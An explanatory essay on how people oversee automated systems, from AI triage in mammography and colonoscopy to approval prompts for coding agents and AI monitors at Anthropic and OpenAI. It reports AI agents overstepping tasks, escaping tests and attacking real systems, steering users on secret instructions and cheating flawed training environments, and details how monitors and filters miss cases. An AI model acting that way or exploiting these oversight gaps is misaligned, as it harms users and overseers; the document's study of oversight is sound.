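Automatically clearing the examinations tagged normal would have missed 45 cancers that radiologists found, 1.6% of the total. Twenty of these were in the group whose radiologists used AI. In that group, the safety net led radiologists to 204 cancers they had first passed as normal. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. However, the estimate relies heavily on the adjustment,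 because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and some used it mainly for examinations tagged normal. A programme could also keep the safety net and have people read every examination.

Vara's monitoring system returns a site to full human reading if its cancer detection rate, recall rate or other signals move outside set limits. Missed cancers would be slow to show up in the detection rate. A site that screens 10,000 women finds about 62 cancers, and at PRAIM's rate AI would wrongly clear one of them. If AI began wrongly clearing five, the site would find about 57, which is well within normal variation. Vara also tracks equipment changes and daily performance signals, which might reveal a fault sooner.

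The number of examinations left for radiologists, and the share of them that contain cancer, depend on the score below which a programme lets AI clear examinations alone. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* uses data from 99,489 women in Norway. If AI alone had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists would have had 70.8% fewer examinations to read, and AI would have missed 21 of the 688 cancers found at screening. The remaining examinations would have contained 23 cancers per 1,000, up from seven.

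Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes another strategy, which accepts the AI's decision to clear or recall a woman when the AI is certain and sends uncertain cases to two radiologists. The AI was certain in 38% of examinations, and the strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading. Radiologists would then read only the cases the AI could not settle, which is close to the job that worried Bainbridge.

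In all of these schemes, the examinations that AI clears belong to other women, so the radiologist knows no less about the woman whose images are on the screen. On a ward, by contrast, the routine checks and the later alarm concern the same patient, so a nurse who gives up the checks may lose context.

Radiologists could still lose their sense of what normal images look like. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a UK paper from 2026, argues that regularly seeing normal images helps radiologists stay confident about calling an image normal, and that trainees need to see them to learn. It also warns that a list of complex cases could be more tiring. Its suggestions include more frequent breaks and mixing some normal images back into the list. The concerns are reasonable, but the paper measures neither effect.

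### Rare cancers are easier to miss

A list with fewer normal images may also make cancers easier to find. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

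In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect among radiologists at a US hospital. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Cancers then made up about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in about three hours, knowing it was a study.

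The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the study session. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers they had missed in the clinic. False alarms were more common in the session, at 27% against 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

The session differed in its consequences as well as its prevalence. A false alarm did not send a real woman for more tests, so the radiologists may have been more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the difference in setting but doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real.

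Finding more cancers this way can mean more false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. These radiologists found more of the cancers than the original screening radiologists had, but they also wrongly suspected cancer in more of the healthy women. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task. People found more targets but got no better at telling them from harmless images, and in one experiment false alarms almost tripled.

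Automatically clearing normal images would raise the share of examinations with cancer from 0.6% to 1.4% in the PRAIM data. Evans and colleagues' test cases had raised it from about 0.3% to 1%, and they thought this change too small to affect the radiologists. Automatic clearing would therefore probably improve detection only slightly through the prevalence effect, unless a programme cleared far more normal images.

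In the MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores so that they would be more alert to cancer in high-risk examinations and slower to recall women with low scores. This may help explain why detection rose while false positives stayed level. But the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the scores and the marks.

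### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI analyzes the video and marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change.

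Without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. This is a before-and-after comparison of medical records, not a randomised test of AI's effect on doctors, and there are several other possible explanations:

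- **The workload and the patients changed.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to the heavier workload as a possible cause.
- **The best results may have been partly luck.** The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 points. Budzyń and colleagues say that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
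- **The doctors may have hurried.** The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

The results with AI also raise doubts about whether doctors merely became worse at working alone. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so it should have made up for more of the fall if that were the only change. A change in patients or workload would lower the rate both with and without AI, and a general loss of attention might do the same.

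To rule out other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument makes it less likely that AI eroded their skills in that time. The doctors also kept practising, doing 47% of their later examinations without AI, so lost practice, which Bainbridge blamed for fading skills, is a poor explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and became less focused without it. If so, the problem might be a habit they could reverse, not deskilling in the strict sense.

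It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but these numbers are too small to rule out harm.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, and van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) have published replies to the study. Budzyń and colleagues, who conducted the study, call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another.

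The colonoscopy study provides no evidence about harder caseloads, because AI took no patients off the doctors' lists. It also provides none about lost context, because doctors still did the whole examination.

If working with AI makes doctors less careful without it, trials that use the same doctors in both groups will overstate AI's benefit. MASAI's radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. There is no obvious sign that their unaided reading got worse. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the standard group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women in the trial and 5.0 in the full trial. This comparison could easily miss a small decline, though, and any early decline would already be reflected in the first figure.

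## People approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request such as "fix the login page", writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again until the code works. It runs commands on the developer's computer, usually with the developer's access rights, so a bad command can delete files or send them to a stranger. Many coding agents therefore use approval prompts, which let the developer allow or refuse a risky step before the agent takes it. When the agent has finished, a person may also review the whole change as a pull request, a proposal to add code to a shared project.

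Developers who approve a coding agent's commands have to work out from the screen what each one is for, whereas they would usually know if they had typed it themselves. This makes approval a good test of whether people judge exceptions worse when they have less context.

### What a prompt leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `../foo`. Codex displayed a dense one-line script and asked for permission to run it. The script checks that the file exists, changes every "hello" in it, then searches for both words. The user could also choose not to see further prompts for `sed -i`, the command that makes the change.

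To judge this prompt, the user would need to know:

- what the script does, which takes some knowledge of shell commands
- where the file is (the two dots mean one folder above the current one) and what else depends on it
- whether a backup exists
- whether the step is part of the task
- whether anything the agent did earlier changes what the step will do
- how much the "don't ask again" option allows, since `sed -i` can edit other files too

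The prompt shows the command but not its effect, which in this case is harmless. Zhong and colleagues also discuss `cargo build`, an everyday command that turns source code into a program. If an attacker has tampered with a library the project uses, this command can read the user's private login key. The prompt would look the same with or without the tampering, so reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the attack.

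Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They list uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 reports and automatic approval by the user in 80. People post about disasters more than about prompts that worked, so these counts don't measure how often either problem occurs. But many of the users in these reports were apparently not reading prompts at all. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because people who get hundreds of uninformative prompts switch them off.

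Even someone who understands a command can miss what it means for the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoices.

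In a test of how much context helps, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
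| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This experiment varied context more directly than any of the hospital studies. People given more context approved far fewer unsafe requests but took at least twice as long. Even those given all the facts approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The experiment may exaggerate how much context helps real users, who might remember their own instructions without a reminder. Dangerous requests are also much rarer in ordinary work, which probably makes them easier to miss, as with rare cancers.

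### How closely people read prompts

Approval fatigue is the counterpart of alarm fatigue. After many harmless prompts, people approve the next one without really looking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex, although they may reject plans over taste rather than safety.

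Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved so many. Testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have cared because they weren't working on their own projects. Developers with something to lose would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing the prompts with its own software, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

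Developers' own accounts are only slightly more favorable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent.

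Some of the steps people approve go beyond the task without being obviously dangerous. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these overstepped the task, for example by reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Salerno and colleagues report that people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

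If a person's attention runs out, asking them for more approvals could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this by assuming that a person judges perfectly up to some number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 prompts, reliability is 60% after 45 prompts and 20% after 65. In a simulation of 125 agent actions with this limit, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the person was asked about every action, compared with 42% when they were asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions.

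The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, which Anthropic's testers suggest is much too generous. If people miss most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, cutting the number of prompts will help less than the model predicts.

Turan also had an AI model review the 125 actions as three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, and found only moderate agreement about which actions were risky. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The cautious character called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Since Turan told the characters to differ in caution, the kappa is poor evidence of how much human reviewers disagree. The result does show that the same action can count as safe or risky depending on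 how much risk someone accepts, and a prompt can't settle how much risk to accept.

### Reviewing the finished change

People who review pull requests have more time than people answering prompts, and can see what the agent produced. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects, mostly during the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. For code from GitHub Copilot, it rose by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3), while the changes for three other agents could be due to chance.

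Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, it rose for 65%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers looked less closely as they got used to agent-written code. But better code also needs fewer comments, and they had no measure of its quality. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, but the agents may still have improved. Approval of agent-written code followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time.

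Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. A command that leaks a password or deletes a private file may leave no trace in the code the developer later reviews.

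The survey also gives some support for the idea that the remaining work is harder. Although 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint, at 59%, was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Wu and colleagues did not ask developers to rate programming without an agent in the same way, so the survey doesn't show that supervision is more demanding than the work it replaced.

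### Watching for trouble instead of checking each step

A developer who stops approving each step may still be supervising. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

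In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watch the output and intervene when needed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as beginning when a developer configures the agent and plans the task.

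The interruption rate is weaker evidence than it looks. New users can stop an unwanted step by refusing a prompt, but users who have turned prompts off have to interrupt, so some of the added interruptions may just replace refusals. An agent that doesn't wait for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

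Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This doesn't contradict the rise in interventions with experience, because it covers different people and counts interventions per session, not per turn. The fall alone could mean that the agent needed less help or that staff paid less attention. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests it needed less help.

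People also say they step in mostly to steer the agent. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching works reasonably well when an agent drifts in the wrong direction for ten minutes, but is much less useful when a command deletes a folder in under a second.

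Skilled supervisors should intervene more often when the agent is wrong than when it is right, whereas complacent ones would miss many of its mistakes. Researchers need to know when the agent was wrong to tell the two apart. They could do this by planting faults in its work, much as Evans and colleagues mixed old mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent set up to produce correct code, code with a hidden fault, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling highly confident, so a developer's sense of being vigilant is not a reliable guide.

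This is what one would expect if people wait for signs of trouble. Testing whether experience helps would require planting both kinds of fault in the everyday work of new and experienced users. If the experienced users caught as many hidden faults while approving fewer steps by hand, that would be good evidence of skill. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

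### When software approves the routine steps

Several companies now let a second AI answer most of the approval prompts. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. OpenAI offers a similar system for Codex, and Cursor offers one for its own coding agents. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* justifies Cursor's version partly by arguing that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

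Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works. The agent can search and read files without approval, and can edit files inside the project, where developers can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the person decides instead.

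In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At those rates, most of the actions it blocks will be harmless unless more than about one in 200 of the agent's actions is dangerous.

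In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, but the agent took these actions without asking, so the user had no chance to object.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's use of a second AI to review the actions of coding agents. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would previously have gone to the user for approval. The second AI approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals, so only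 three actions reached a person.

Those three prompts are probably harder to judge than the average one, because the second AI considered the actions too risky and the agent found no alternative. A larger share of these actions are probably dangerous, which might make people more alert. But the user may have been doing something else for an hour and may need time to catch up, as Bainbridge's operators did when they arrived early for a shift. Trębacz and colleagues report how rarely people get these prompts, but do not report how well people judge them.

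Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. Mistakes do the most damage there, and a developer who leaves all other actions to the automatic check will have had little recent practice at reading approval prompts.

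## People reviewing what AI monitors flag

AI companies run so many agents on their own work that nobody could approve each step. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). By November, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 5.7 days of work for every day of human work. Both companies therefore use other AI models, called monitors, to read transcripts of what the agents did and flag anything suspicious. Only a few of the flagged cases reach a human reviewer, whereas Kaiser's remote nurses read the chart behind every alert.

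### From millions of transcripts to about 50

Anthropic described its process in a risk report of August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes the description in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of that document. It has four steps:

1. Monitors read transcripts and flag signs of trouble, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the task or weakening the company's security.
2. A second automatic stage discards flags that have common innocent causes.
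3. A summarising tool condenses the remaining cases and picks out the most worrying actions.
4. Researchers who study how to keep untrustworthy AI under control read about 50 cases a week and escalate some of them.

The summarising tool condenses individual transcripts, then condenses the summaries. Anthropic says this can reveal harms that only show up across many interactions, such as click farms, which generate fake clicks. A reviewer reading one transcript at a time would probably miss them.

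The flag rate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from that rate. The figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

| | Transcripts a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by agents | 50 to 100 million (estimate) | |
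| Flagged by monitors | About 100,000 | One or two in every 1,000 transcripts |
| Read by a person | About 50 | One in 2,000 flags, or one in 1 to 2 million transcripts |

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues infer from its figures that the company escalated between one transcript in 100,000 and one in 10,000 for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the two aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figure is for cases escalated, while Anthropic's is for cases read.

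These figures leave out employees who look at their own agents' work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists informal monitoring during ordinary use as a separate safeguard. This safeguard may be shrinking. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews.

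Mowshowitz also reports that the second automatic stage cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it discarded most of the true positives. If the 100,000 weekly flags were counted before this stage, and nearly all are false, roughly 540 would remain after it. People read about 50, so the summaries largely determine which flags they see.

A filter that loses most of the true flags can still be useful. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flags are true and the filter keeps 40 of them. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen flags a week would find a true one about every 20 weeks without the filter, and three or four every week with it.

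In this example, the filter keeps 60 true flags a week from reaching a person. Mowshowitz thinks this would probably be tolerable if the losses were random, since a problem that kept happening would eventually get through. But if the filter consistently discarded one kind of problem, people might never learn that it existed.

### What a reviewer needs to know

An agent that deletes 10,000 files may be wrecking a project or tidying up after an experiment. To tell which, a reviewer has to know what the employee who set the task wanted. The written instructions may be short, and the researchers who read Anthropic's flags usually didn't write those instructions. They could ask the employee, who may have to remember one of many tasks from several days earlier. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. If another agent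 set the task, there may be nobody to ask.

A reviewer also needs to know what is normal for the kind of agent being monitored. People who read only the 50 most alarming cases a week see very little ordinary work, much like radiologists whose worklists no longer include normal images. This may matter less for AI researchers, who presumably use similar agents every day.

Summaries save time but can leave out the detail that explains an action. The reviewer can still read the full transcript, but it may be long. In the security incidents described below, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval prompts suggests that such missing context matters.

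Neither company has published a similar experiment on its reviewers, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes mistakes in a related job, reviewing the environments in which its models train. These environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat, because cheating gets a good score. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to rule on each one.

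By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It reinstated those only after repairs. But reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so those flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why. The reviewers may have been overloaded, used to false positives, or lacking context. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the people responsible for each environment to make the flags more precise. Working with them would help if lack of context was part of the problem, because they know what the environment was for.

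### Seven months to find an incident

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computer systems during a security test, and Anthropic found out in August.

The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access. But an outside partner had built the exercise and somebody had set it up wrongly, so Claude could reach the internet. Three other incidents of the same kind involved later models. In one, Claude attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's.

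A person reading these transcripts without knowing about the faulty setup would have had trouble spotting the problem. The assigned task was to break into a machine, so an attack was not in itself a sign that something was wrong. The reviewer had to realise that the target was real, even though the instructions suggested it was not.

But most of the delay had a simpler cause. Anthropic writes that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The weekly reading of 50 cases can hardly have delayed the review of transcripts that never entered the queue.

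The discovery went through several stages:

- In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases.
- Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents.
- In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed. The January incident was in it.
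- Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

No team of people could have done the last search, but it began because people had learned something from outside the company and knew what to look for. The missing transcripts turned up during a different job, much as a nurse might notice that a patient looks grey while taking a food order. One example can't show how often this happens, but a person who sees only selected flags has fewer chances to notice something they weren't looking for.

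Even careful readers can misjudge a transcript. In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that they were. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that this reasoning was biased, because Claude had dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements. The investigators had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with the evidence altered, and examined the models' internal activity. A reviewer with 50 cases a week can't do that for each one.

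It is also unclear who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic about this in a follow-up letter, and also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company, had noticed odd activity before 23 July. Late discovery has legal consequences too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report a serious incident starts only when the company knows about it.

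In another case, reviewers received no flags. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards for the outside workers who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting turned off the record of flagged conversations. These were people's chats rather than agents' work, but in either case a reviewer can't tell from an empty queue alone whether nothing is wrong or the flags are not arriving.

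### How long a flag waits

A correct flag is of limited use if the agent keeps working while the flag awaits action. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three stages: from the agent's action to the flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In their example, an OpenAI agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

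The reviewer here may have needed time to understand what the agent was doing or to find someone who could stop it. Getting someone's attention was not the slow part, since OpenAI expects staff either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. An unsure reviewer also has a reason to keep reading, because stopping a large run can waste expensive work.

Pistillo and colleagues also worry about surges in flags. They calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 a week, the backlog could take years to clear (100 weeks). The example is unrealistic because Anthropic's monitors already produce 5,000 flags about every eight hours, and nobody tries to read them all. In an emergency, reviewers would look for the common cause, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could probably work faster. A more likely danger is that one fault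 would produce enough flags to take up all 50 weekly reviews, leaving none for an unrelated problem.

If a model in one of Anthropic's security tests tries to escape the test or unexpectedly gets internet access, software now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. Because the agent has stopped, the reviewer can take as long as necessary, but still has to find out what the agent was supposed to be doing.

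### Is selected review enough?

One reason to review only selected transcripts is that there are so many. At ten minutes each, reading 50 million a week would take more than 200,000 full-time reviewers, while reading only the 100,000 flagged ones would take about 400. People can't read everything, but a company could choose to read far more than 50 flags.

It is less clear that reviewing the extra flags would help. The filters would have discarded these flags or ranked them as less worrying, so the 400 reviewers would spend nearly all their time on false positives. Alarm fatigue in hospitals and approval fatigue among developers both suggest that many reviewers would soon stop reading carefully. They might pay more attention to fifty well-chosen cases than to a queue of 100,000.

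Pistillo and colleagues argue that human oversight is getting weaker, for three reasons. Reviewers see only what AI passes on to them. Agents produce so much work, so quickly, that reviewers are pushed towards approving it without real thought or handing the review to more AI. And as agents take on more abstract work, such as setting research priorities, people may lose track of what the agents are trying to achieve, why, and how.

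Their point about filtering is the strongest, because reviewers can't correct an automatic stage's mistake in a case they never see. Volume is a weaker objection to this arrangement, since the filters exist to limit how many cases reach reviewers. The concern about abstract work is plausible but mostly a prediction.

Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo Research, which has an interest in the answer. Apollo's *Reducing the risk* describes a monitoring tool it is building for coding agents and its plans to concentrate on evaluations inside AI companies. The report recommends that outsiders check what companies disclose, which is close to a service Apollo provides. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, which uses the companies' own figures.

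The two sides disagree partly because nobody has published a test of the human reviewers. Apollo has tested the automatic checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products by planting faults in real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review what those checks flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did little testing of either the summarising tool or the people who read its output. OpenAI still plans to develop standards for how reliable its reviewers should be.

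Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the examiners already know. Such tests probably overstate performance, since people who suspect a test pay more attention. They would still be much more informative than the number of cases read, which doesn't measure whether the reader reached the right answer.

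Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this themselves. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Decisions companies still leave to people

People at these companies still set the overall direction of research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they also decide whether to take major steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model to staff or the public, or weakening the oversight of agents. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of safety policy make these decisions.

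People also still make some smaller decisions. When Anthropic resumed training after its summer incidents, it kept some high-risk environments paused until someone could review them by hand.

It is less clear which decisions will stay with people as agents improve. In a November 2026 filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic said it was considering requiring people to review and approve "certain decisions", but Pistillo and colleagues note that it has not specified which. Meanwhile, agents are making more of the lower-level choices. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports that this share was below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

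Leaving a decision to a person slows all the work that depends on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents get faster, they could do more work during each wait, so it becomes more tempting to let an agent decide.

People who make major decisions also depend on information that AI has prepared. AI agents help create the tests for new models, then filter, summarise and analyse the results. An executive deciding whether to release a model may therefore have the same difficulty as someone reviewing flags, with more at stake and no easy way to tell what the summary left out.

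People may also simply follow the agent's advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each participant's AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how often the agents changed people's minds, because some participants would have chosen the same option anyway.

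## Designing the human role in AI oversight

In both hospitals and AI companies, reviewers work from a filtered queue in which most flags are false, and they can't tell from the flags what the filter missed. They also tend to get a case partway through, without having seen how it began. Overseeing AI agents differs from nursing in other ways, some of which make oversight easier.

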